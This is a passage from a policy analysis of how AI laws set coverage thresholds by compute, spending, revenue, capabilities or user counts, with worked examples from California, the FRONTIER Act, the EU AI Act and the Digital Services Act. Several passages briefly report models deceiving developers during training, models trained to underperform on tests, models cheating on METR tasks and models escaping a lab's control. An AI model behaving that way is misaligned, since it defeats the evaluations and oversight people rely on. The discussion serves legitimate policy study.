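The definition also includes money spent on security and evaluation. A developer spending $980 million would cross the threshold if it spent another $25 million on safety testing. The European Commission avoided a similar incentive to skip testing by leaving evaluations out of its compute count. The bill's drafters could also exclude testing, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary development as testing. The incentive to skip testing affects only developers near the threshold, so the simpler definition may be worth keeping.

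The bill counts spending on any kind of artificial intelligence, including a carmaker's driving software. This does little harm because the bill covers a company only if it has also trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower definition needs no compute test, but a company could dispute whether its research aimed at human-level reasoning.

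Lawmakers have also tried thresholds based on spending on a single model. The final version of SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and also met the threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's law had a similar minimum until amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) thinks such tests are unworkable. Its *What Counts as an AI Startup* calls total training cost "nearly impossible to measure", because many developers begin with an open model, fine-tune it, or combine parts that others built. This is a fair criticism of a test that assigns costs to one model, but a weaker one of a company-wide total, which counts all spending regardless of the model it went into.

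Lawmakers must also choose between research spending and capital spending, which goes to lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a threshold of about $1 billion a year in either. Anthropic (2026), a June proposal, kept the figure but mentions only AI research and development. Counting capital spending would make it easier to cover a company that builds its own data centers, but the total could also include data centers the company builds to rent out.

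### What revenue captures and misses

Revenue is a more familiar measure than spending because auditors check it every year and many laws already use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of the Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its record-keeping duties.

a16z argues that revenue also measures something relevant, because it shows when a product has reached the market and people are using it. A company with substantial sales can probably afford lawyers and compliance staff too. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* adds that startups and giant companies are both trying to build successful models, so a test based on development will not separate them. The firm invests in startups that a revenue test would exempt, and its argument should be read with that in mind.

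The cost of compliance is still a reasonable concern. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) describes audits and pre-release evaluations as a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier. She says the effect will depend on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. Revenue only partly shows who can pay, since a young company may have little revenue but billions of dollars from investors.

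Money from investors does not count as revenue. A laboratory can raise $5 billion, spend it on chips and researchers, train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and report zero gross revenue because it has nothing to sell. Its revenue may stay at zero for years if it uses the model only for its own research, but someone could still steal the model, or the model could escape the laboratory's control.

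Revenue also understates how widely a developer's models are used when the developer gives them away. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its R1 model, so people can download and run it without paying the company.

Some of these problems depend on which revenue the law counts. The state laws count a company's gross revenue from every line of business, while Anthropic proposes to count only "AI-derived revenue". A retailer with $100 billion in sales that spends $200 million training one model above 10^26 operations for its own use would be a large frontier developer under California's law, but probably not under Anthropic's test. If the model recommends products to shoppers, though, the retailer and its regulator could argue for a long time about how much of the $100 billion comes from AI. Counting gross revenue avoids that argument, and the compute test already excludes retailers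 that have not trained such a model.

The FRONTIER Act does not define "gross revenues," which could matter because its revenue floor is only $50 million. A laboratory with $2 billion of investors' money in the bank at 4% would earn $80 million a year in interest. If interest counted as revenue, the laboratory would pass the floor in less than eight months without any customers. A court might well exclude interest, because companies that are not lenders normally report it separately from revenue.

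### How the FRONTIER Act combines revenue and spending

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", and the large tier's figures fit that description. Its revenue floor of $50 million over 36 months averages less than $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's $500 million annual threshold. Its spending floor of $1 billion averages $333 million a year. A laboratory that has spent heavily and is just beginning to sell products would therefore enter the large tier long before it counted as large under California's threshold.

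A laboratory that sells nothing would not count as a large developer, because a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending conditions. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion over 36 months and had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, where developers must publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others. Only large developers must report catastrophic risks from internal use, so this laboratory would be exempt even though it used its models only internally.

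The gap is wider in the top tier, where revenue must exceed $5 billion, half the $10 billion spending floor. In the large tier, the revenue floor is one-twentieth of the spending floor. If the same laboratory earned $60 million, it would need a framework and an audit, but it still would not have to retain an independent verification organization for continuing review.

The revenue floor seems unnecessary, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit whether or not it has customers. Congress could cover such companies by deleting the revenue condition, so that high spending alone would be enough, as it is in Anthropic's proposal.

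### Look-back periods and the date of coverage

Two laws with similar thresholds can cover a developer at quite different times if their look-back periods differ. Imagine a company founded in January 2024 that has already trained a model above 10^26 operations. Its revenue and AI spending are spread evenly within each year:

| Year | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0 | $0 |
| 2025 | $10 million | $0.4 billion |
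| 2026 | $30 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2027 | $700 million | $4 billion |

Under SB 53's calendar-year test, the company first exceeds $500 million in 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028.

For comparison, treat the FRONTIER Act as if it were already in force. On the first of each month, it adds up the previous 36 months:

| Test date | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Large tier? |
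|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | $10m + $15m = $25m | $0.4bn + $0.6bn = $1.0bn | No, revenue too low |
| January 1, 2027 | $0 + $10m + $30m = $40m | $0 + $0.4bn + $1.2bn = $1.6bn | No, revenue too low |
| February 1, 2027 | $10m + $30m + $58.3m = $98.3m | $0.4bn + $1.2bn + $0.33bn = $1.93bn | Yes |

The $58.3 million is one-twelfth of the company's 2027 revenue. The company enters the large tier on February 1, 2027, eleven months before California would treat it as large. It had met the spending condition in July 2026 and stayed outside the tier for the next seven months only because its revenue was too low. It would then have 90 days to publish a safety framework, assuming the bill's initial one-year grace period had ended.

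The earlier date depends on both the low revenue floor and the monthly test. If the FRONTIER Act kept its thresholds but tested companies only on January 1, this company would fall short in 2027, with $40 million in revenue, and become large in January 2028, the same month as in California. If California kept its $500 million threshold but checked revenue for the previous 12 months each month, the company would become large on October 1, 2027.

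A spending test with no revenue condition would cover the company even earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover it from January 2026 because it planned to spend $1.2 billion that year. That is two years before it would enter California's large tier. If the company never sold anything, this difference would be permanent, and by the end of 2027 it would have spent $5.6 billion without entering the large tier in California or under the FRONTIER Act.

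Frequent tests also reduce what a developer can gain by moving transactions between periods. A developer heading for $505 million in annual revenue could delay a $10 million contract from December to January and avoid California's large tier for another year. Under a monthly test with a rolling total, a similar delay would usually postpone coverage by only a month.

A long look-back period keeps developers covered longer after they shrink. Suppose the company in the example stops all AI development at the end of 2027 but keeps selling its existing model. It would remain in the FRONTIER Act's large tier until November 1, 2030, when only two months of its 2027 spending, about $667 million, would still count. That may be longer than necessary for a company that has stopped building models, but its customers would still be using a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

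## Using capabilities or user numbers as the trigger

A legislature could set its threshold on what a model can do or how many people use it, instead of on compute, revenue or spending. Capability is the trigger most directly related to the risk, but someone has to test a model to know whether it meets the threshold. User numbers are easier to collect. The European Union has used them since 2023 to decide which online platforms need its closest supervision, and in August 2026 it brought ChatGPT under the same rule.

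### What a capability trigger requires

A capability trigger would cover any developer whose model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^26. It would not cover a developer whose model was enormous but had no dangerous abilities. Lawmakers would not have to lower the threshold as training methods improved, because the threshold would not depend on how the developer produced the ability.

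The idea of using capabilities as a trigger is older than the AI laws now in force. After a series of workshops on how to define frontier AI, Toner and Fist listed scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) among the measures that could supplement compute. They also noted that some people use "frontier AI" for models at or beyond the current state of the art, while others mean any model above a certain level of risk. A capability threshold has to keep rising if it follows the state of the art, but can stay fixed if it is tied to a particular danger.

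To write a capability trigger, a legislature has to name the capability, choose a test, say who runs it, and set a pass mark and a date. In the case of biological weapons, a model might answer exam questions about viruses, find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, or coach a beginner through months of practical work. A model that does very well on the exam may still be a poor coach. Testers can't let volunteers make a weapon, so they use written questions or harmless substitutes. A capability trigger therefore still depends on a proxy, although one closer to the real ability than compute is.

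Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can name the right properties yet. One of their examples is deception. Some early experiments suggest that sophisticated models might deceive their developers to preserve their original goals during training, but researchers disagree about whether this predicts how models will behave in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a trigger that names a dangerous property if models began to show one clearly. Until then, they argue, much of the value of regulation is in helping the government learn which properties are dangerous and when they appear. A law that takes effect only after someone has found the danger cannot help much with that learning.

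The timing of a capability test is a separate problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A compute threshold can cover an unfinished model, as California's does, but a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. If the law requires the test just before release, the developer may already have used the model internally for months. The result also goes out of date as users find better prompts and connect the model to better tools, so someone would have to repeat the test after release.

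### Developers that choose not to look

A capability trigger can reward a developer for not testing its models thoroughly. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model is good at breaking into computer networks. Proving it would bring $20 million a year in audits and other compliance costs. If the law covers only developers whose models have shown such an ability in a test, the developer can avoid those costs by not testing. If it wants to look responsible, it can run a weak test that gives the model no tools, little time to reason or only a few attempts. A competitor that tests thoroughly and finds the ability pays the $20 million. Such a law could leave the public knowing less than it would with no law, because it would discourage the testing that developers now do voluntarily.

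The usual reply is to make testing compulsory, so that developers can't avoid coverage by not testing. But the legislature then has to decide who must test. It can't reasonably require this of every student who trains a small model, so it needs another threshold, such as compute or spending, for the duty to test. The FRONTIER Act applies numerical thresholds first and capability assessments second. Test results can still determine which developers have heavier duties, but not which developers have to test in the first place.

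To discourage developers from avoiding tests, a legislature could also presume that any model above a modest compute threshold has the dangerous capability until a proper test shows otherwise. A developer that skipped the test would then have the full set of duties, so one with a harmless model would want to test it promptly. The presumption would still depend on a compute count, but the threshold could be low because developers could escape the heavier duties by showing that their models lack the capability.

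Compulsory tests do not help much if the developer decides how hard to try. Toner and Fist thought it was still too early to put specific tests into law, because experts had not yet agreed on which tests to use. They suggested that developers first report the tests they already ran, and that regulators gradually turn these into requirements. To keep developers from "grading their own homework", they wanted the government to build its own expertise and support outside auditors.

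How much an outside tester can learn about a model depends on its access. If it can use only the public version, which refuses dangerous requests, it measures the refusals and may learn little about the underlying ability. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test and later undo the training. To catch this, the tester needs a version without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and enough time and compute to try seriously to bring out the hidden ability. It also needs some independence from the developer, which is harder to secure if the developer chooses and pays it.

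### How far a score depends on the method

Even a tester with full access makes choices that can decide whether a developer is covered. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that humans can solve. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers between steps. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. If a law covered developers whose models scored at least 80%, OpenAI would be covered under the second harness but not the first.

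ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different companies. For a safety law, the higher score is probably the better guide, because a malicious user would look for the software harness that gets the most out of a model. But a regulator that used the best available harness for each model would have to keep searching for better ones, and a developer could reasonably complain that its rivals had faced an easier test.

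Capability measurements can also depend on how tests are scored. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, mainly uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, about one working week, the scoring of those attempts would determine whether the model crossed it.

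One reason to count an attempt as a failure when the model cheats is that the model has not shown it can do the task. But if it cheated by finding a flaw in the testing software, it has shown some skill at finding software flaws, which a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know. A statute that specified only "a time horizon above 40 hours" would let whoever ran the test decide how to count such attempts.

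Test results also depend on how many attempts the rules allow. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts will probably fail if it gets one try. If it gets 20 independent tries, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). An attacker can often keep trying, so a test that allows one attempt understates the danger from a model that is cheap to run again.

Chance can also determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose a law covers models that answer at least 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and a model would get 65% right on an endlessly long test. It would still score below 60 about one time in eight. If the developer could take the test five times, with fresh questions each time, and report only the lowest score, it would have nearly an even chance of avoiding coverage. A longer test would reduce the effect of chance, and requiring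 developers to report every result to the regulator would stop them from choosing which score to submit.

A legislature can settle all these points in advance by specifying the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. The more it specifies, the easier it is for a developer to prepare a model for that test. Leaving the details to a regulator reduces this problem but gives developers less warning of what will count.

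### How the EU can designate a model

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working capability trigger. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition without changing, once other models become sufficiently more capable.

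The European Commission can designate a named model below the compute threshold if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as estimated cost, training time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including specialized ones such as biological sequences;
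- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users there;
- the number of registered end users.

Apart from the presumption about business users, the Annex sets no minimum figures and doesn't say how to weigh the criteria. The Commission could therefore designate an efficient model with extensive reasoning training, which a compute count tends to miss, and could consider the tools it can use. But a developer whose model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train and does very well on benchmarks can't tell from the Annex whether it will be covered.

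The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months after the decision and give new and detailed reasons. The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it when the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power partly answers the complaint that developers can avoid coverage by not testing their models, since the Commission can do its own evaluation.

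The Commission first has to suspect that a model poses systemic risk. A developer that believes its model is below the threshold does not have to notify anyone. Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, but those that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. For an exempt model, the Commission would depend largely on published results and outside researchers. Anyone can download and test an open model, so the information may be easier to find than for a closed one, but somebody still has to run the dangerous-capability tests and tell the Commission about them.

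### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

Regulators have much more experience with user numbers than with capabilities. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, the threshold exists because a service with an audience that large can create or amplify risks to society, including risks to public debate, consumers and public security.

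Each company counts its own users. At least every six months, it must publish a separate average for each platform or search engine it runs, covering the past six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) sets out who should count. On a platform, this includes sellers, advertisers and anyone who sees content, even without an account or a purchase. On a search engine, only people who enter a query and see results count. A company may leave out bots if it can identify them. It should avoid counting a person twice for using a phone and a laptop, but it may not track people to do so.

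The Commission then decides whether to designate the service. It may use the company's figure, ask for more information or rely on other data, but it must first give the company a chance to respond. A designated service has four months to comply, and the Commission revokes the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year. The service's duties include assessing the risks it poses, undergoing yearly outside audits and giving researchers access to data. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts the maximum fine for violations at 6% of global annual revenue.

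Averaging over six months delays coverage of a fast-growing service. Suppose a new service has 20 million users in its first month and gains 10 million each month. It passes 45 million in the fourth month, when it has 50 million. Its six-month average reaches 45 million only at the end of the sixth month, when it has 70 million. The four months to comply begin only after the company has published the figure and the Commission has acted on it.

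Many services report figures below the threshold. Airbnb reported about 33.5 million for the six months to January 2024 in its *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union*. The photo library Pexels stated only that it had fewer than 45 million users in the first half of 2026. An outsider can't tell from such a statement whether the figure was 5 million or 44 million, or whether it is approaching the threshold.

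### Disputes over who counts

Companies have challenged six designations in court, according to Garot. The most useful case for anyone drafting a threshold is that of Zalando, an online fashion shop that sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers. The Act treats it as a platform only for the outside sellers' goods. Zalando estimated that it had about 30 million relevant users, based on the outside sellers' share of sales. The Commission counted all of the site's visitors, more than 83 million.

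The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's designation of Zalando in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from outside sellers. For some products sold by both Zalando and outside sellers, the page looked the same whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing details such as size. The Commission could therefore treat all visitors as having seen the outside sellers' information. Zalando has appealed.

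The ruling makes the company bear the consequences of poor records, which is sensible because the company designs the site and keeps the data. The court's reasoning on errors is less convincing. Garot reports that the court considered overestimates harmless for designation, because designation depends only on whether a service is above 45 million, whereas underestimates would defeat the law's purpose. But an overestimate harms a service whose true number is below the threshold. Zalando's true number could have been anywhere between its own figure of 30 million and the Commission's 83 million.

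The adult video site Stripchat is one example. Its owner, Technius, used data from the analytics company Similarweb to report about 31.8 million users in February 2023. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), Technius had removed 49% of visitors as "bounces", people who looked at one page and left. The Commission objected that Similarweb's count of unique visitors already excluded many of these people. Without Technius's deduction, the total was about 62 million, and the Commission designated the site in December 2023.

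ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) reports that Similarweb later revised its method and put the figure for the same period at 37.3 million. On this estimate, the site had never reached the threshold. The General Court still upheld the designation on October 14, 2026, because it judged the decision on the data available when the Commission made it. Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande* reports that the court also found Technius's method had "artificially" reduced the count. The Commission had already ended the designation in May 2025, about 17 months after making it.

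Technius may have used a bad method and still been right that it was below the threshold. The court's rule is practical, because otherwise a later change in somebody's software could undo any designation. But the rule also left Technius with more than a year of duties that, going by the best current estimate, it should not have had.

Courts do not always accept the Commission's reliance on user figures. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook's Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that also uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users. The Commission had used too narrow a set of data, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*.

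Much of this trouble comes from the lack of an official counting method. The Digital Services Act allows the Commission to adopt a binding one, but by November 2026 it had not done so. The General Court accepted this in the Stripchat case, reasoning that companies could choose a reliable method that suited their service. Meta and TikTok later challenged the supervisory fees that large services pay, which depend partly on user numbers. Garot reports that the court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have first set out its method in a formal legal act. The court gave the Commission a year to do so, and the Commission has appealed. An AI law with a user threshold could avoid several years of such litigation by including the counting method.

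### How ChatGPT came under the Act

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI publishes an EU user figure only for ChatGPT's web search function, not for the whole chatbot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* recorded the function's early growth to just below the designation threshold in March 2025. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is more than four times the threshold.

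| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, eleven months after the end of the first period in which its average number of users exceeded 45 million. The Commission was still assessing the service in April, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*. Nobody disputed that the number was high enough, but it was unclear whether a law written for platforms and search engines applied to a chatbot. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The European Commission's *Commission designates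 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance, more than fifteen months after the end of that first period. A law written for AI systems would have avoided the argument about categories, though it would have needed its own definition of a user.

Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read it more broadly. They note that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions, and that OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the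 chat function in its own right.

The Commission has divided a product before. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp's "channels" feature, which had 51.7 million monthly users, but not the messaging service, Reuters reported. If only some functions count, the company's design choices affect the total. OpenAI could reduce its count by having ChatGPT search the web less often and answer more questions from what the model learned in training, even if just as many people used it. With 185.6 million users, OpenAI could not realistically get below the threshold this way, but a smaller chatbot with 50 million might.

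### What user counts leave out

User numbers are a reasonable measure of some risks. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or slants its answers about an election, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. The Digital Services Act's duties concern risks of this sort, such as harm to children, mental health and elections. But a biological or cyber attack might need only one capable user, so a model with 10,000 users could be as dangerous in this respect as one with 100 million.

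A model that a developer uses only internally has no outside users and may earn no revenue, even if the risk of theft or escape is serious. A law with a user threshold would cover that model only if the developer also offered another product with enough users to meet the threshold and the law's duties applied to all the developer's models.

The users of an open-weight model are almost impossible to count. A developer can report how often people downloaded the weights from its own page, but one person may download them five times and never run the model, while a company may download them once and serve a million customers. Other people can also republish the files. The developer has no contact with most users and often no lawful way to monitor them.

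Many people also use a model through another company's product. Suppose a developer sells access to 200 companies, and each builds the model into an app with a million users. The model reaches up to 200 million people, but the developer may have no registered end users of its own, and its 200 business customers are far below the 10,000 business users at which the AI Act presumes high reach. A legislature could add the app companies' users to the developer's total, as it might add affiliates' revenue, but the developer would need figures from all 200 customers and some way to avoid counting the same person more than once.

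User counts are even less informative for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An employee who runs 5,000 agents overnight counts as one user. Websites that the agents visit may exclude them from their own user counts as bots. The number of tasks or the compute used to run them would better reflect the scale of use, but a developer would have to measure either one across its own servers and its customers' machines.

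## Setting the level, combining triggers and updating them

Every trigger misses some developers that a legislature would want to supervise, so most coverage rules combine two or three triggers. A legislature can test a combination before enacting it by listing the developers it wants to cover and some it wants to leave out, applying each candidate rule to the list, and projecting the result a few years ahead. The list has to come first, because drafters who start with a round number such as 10^26 may not find out whom it covers until after the law has passed.

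### Testing six rules on five developers

The five developers below are invented. Each developer's annual revenue and AI spending have stayed constant for the past three years, so its 36-month totals are three times the annual figures. The laboratories earn all their revenue from AI, and the retailer sells no AI products.

| Developer | Largest model | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
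| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | $0 | $3 billion |
| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $1 billion | $600 million |
| Retailer with one large model | 2 × 10^26 | $60 billion | $300 million |
| Open-weight developer, widely used | 5 × 10^24 | $40 million | $150 million |

Suppose the legislature wants to impose full duties on the three laboratories because each will keep building stronger models. It would accept lighter duties for the retailer, which has no plans for a successor to its model, though somebody could steal the current one. It would want to cover the open-weight developer only if tests showed that its model had a dangerous ability.

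| Rule | Established | No product | Efficient | Retailer | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million gross revenue | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| More than $1 billion a year in AI spending | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
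| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The combination in the state laws does badly on this list because it misses two of the three laboratories and imposes full duties on the retailer. California's lighter tier does cover the laboratory with no product, along with the retailer, because both meet the compute test. The combination may look better among real companies. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says that in practice the combination applies to a handful of major ones.

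Anthropic's framework matches the list exactly, but five invented developers can't show that it always would. If the efficient laboratory earned $400 million instead of $1 billion, the framework would miss it too. Drafters should therefore vary the figures to see which results change easily. The retailer spent $900 million over 36 months, and another $40 million a year would put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier. If the efficient laboratory used just over 25% more compute, every rule in the table except the spending test would cover it.

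None of the six rules covers the open-weight developer. A compute threshold low enough to do so would also cover many developers of harmless models, so a power to designate individual models suits this case better.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

A developer can escape a rule that joins its conditions with "and" by staying below any one of them, and it will naturally choose the one that is easiest to keep low. If the rule uses "or" instead, the developer has to stay below all of them. The FRONTIER Act's large tier joins three conditions (compute, revenue and spending) with "and", and it covers only one of the five developers.

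Changing "and" to "or" doesn't always fix the problem. If the FRONTIER Act required either $50 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending, it would cover the laboratory with no product, but it would also cover the retailer, whose revenue is thousands of times the threshold. Each condition in an "or" rule has to justify coverage by itself, and $50 million in gross revenue does not. Deleting the Act's revenue condition would work better. Anthropic's "or" rule leaves the retailer out because it counts only revenue from AI.

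The other common design joins a compute test to a modest spending test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes covering developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This rule would cover the established laboratory and the laboratory with no product. It would also cover the retailer if a third of its AI budget went on training.

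Any rule that covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations would miss developers that train capable models with less compute. A legislature that wants to cover them can lower the compute threshold and rely on the company test to exempt small firms, as Anthropic's framework does.

### Why developers stop short of a sharp step

A developer slightly above a threshold can sometimes avoid the duties by shrinking a little. Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold at which total costs jump, and the size of the jump determines how much a firm will give up to stay below the threshold.

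Suppose a law imposes duties that cost a developer $20 million over the commercial life of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier version of California's law, reports expert estimates that a run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the run costs $80 million, each additional 10^25 operations costs $8 million. If each addition of that size brings in $12 million, the developer gains $4 million from it.

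A developer that wanted to use 1.4 × 10^26 operations would stop at 10^26, because it would lose $16 million by stopping but avoid $20 million in duties. The break-even point is 1.5 × 10^26, where the loss is also $20 million. The legislature could instead split the same duties into four tiers that cost $5 million each, starting at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

| Planned compute | Loss from stopping at 10^26 | With one $20 million step | With four $5 million steps |
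|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $4 million | Stops at 10^26 | Stops at 10^26 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $8 million | Stops at 10^26 | Trains as planned |
| 1.4 × 10^26 | $16 million | Stops at 10^26 | Trains as planned |
| 1.6 × 10^26 | $24 million | Trains as planned | Stops at 1.5 × 10^26 |

Tiers do not eliminate the incentive to stay below a threshold. Two of the four developers still do so, but the one that stops at 1.5 × 10^26 already has the first tier's duties, so the regulator knows about it and receives its reports. With a single threshold, the regulator neither knows about nor receives reports from three of the four.

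Developers that cross a threshold may have to join an industry body and accept dues, audits and whatever rules the body writes later. That burden is large and hard to predict, so a cautious developer might stay well below the threshold. The body could reduce the initial burden by giving developers near the threshold a lighter form of membership that requires incident reports but not audits.

The calculation assumes that developers stay below the threshold by using less compute. A developer that can instead argue that 2 × 10^25 operations went into exempt work gets below the threshold without losing any capability, so vague counting rules make staying below it more attractive.

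When firms respond to a notch, an unusually large number of firms or projects end up just below the threshold, a pattern called bunching. In the example with one step, there would be unusually many models at or slightly below 10^26 operations and almost none between 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26. Economists estimate the effect by fitting a smooth curve to the number of firms or projects at sizes farther from the threshold, then comparing the curve with the actual numbers near it. Banks have bunched below asset thresholds and power projects below size limits.

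Outsiders would have trouble seeing whether AI models bunch at 10^26 operations, because there are few large models and many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.3 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26. The absence of visible bunching is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

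### The chips that Nvidia redesigned

The clearest example in the AI industry is the US Commerce Department's October 2022 rule requiring licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that had both a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

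Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a similarly modified version of its faster H100, the H800. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia had to reduce only one specification, and it chose the one its customers needed less. The slower links made it harder to combine thousands of chips for a large training run, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s.

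The Commerce Department rewrote the measure in October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer condition, so a high enough processing score alone would trigger the license requirement. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from getting around the limit by selling several smaller chips in place of a large one. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. The H20 had much less processing power, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models, a strength the processing score did not measure. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a license for the H20 as well.

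Nvidia complied with the rules throughout and did so openly. The episode shows that a capable firm can redesign a product around a published number much faster than the regulator responds. The regulator took a year to make its first correction. The H20 decision was closer to a designation than to a new threshold, since officials named the chip they wanted to cover.

An AI developer can't copy this exactly, because training compute is a single number and a smaller total usually means a weaker model. But if a law applies only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, a developer can avoid coverage by adjusting its revenue without changing the model.

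### How many models will cross the thresholds

A rule that covers the right developers today may cover far too many in a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the most detailed public forecast. It first projects the compute of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the compute of other models, relative to that run, will be distributed roughly as it has been in the past, and counts how many models exceed each threshold.

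In Epoch AI's dataset, the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The forecast has three scenarios:

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast leaves out models that developers keep secret, and it counts a base model and its later versions as one model. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

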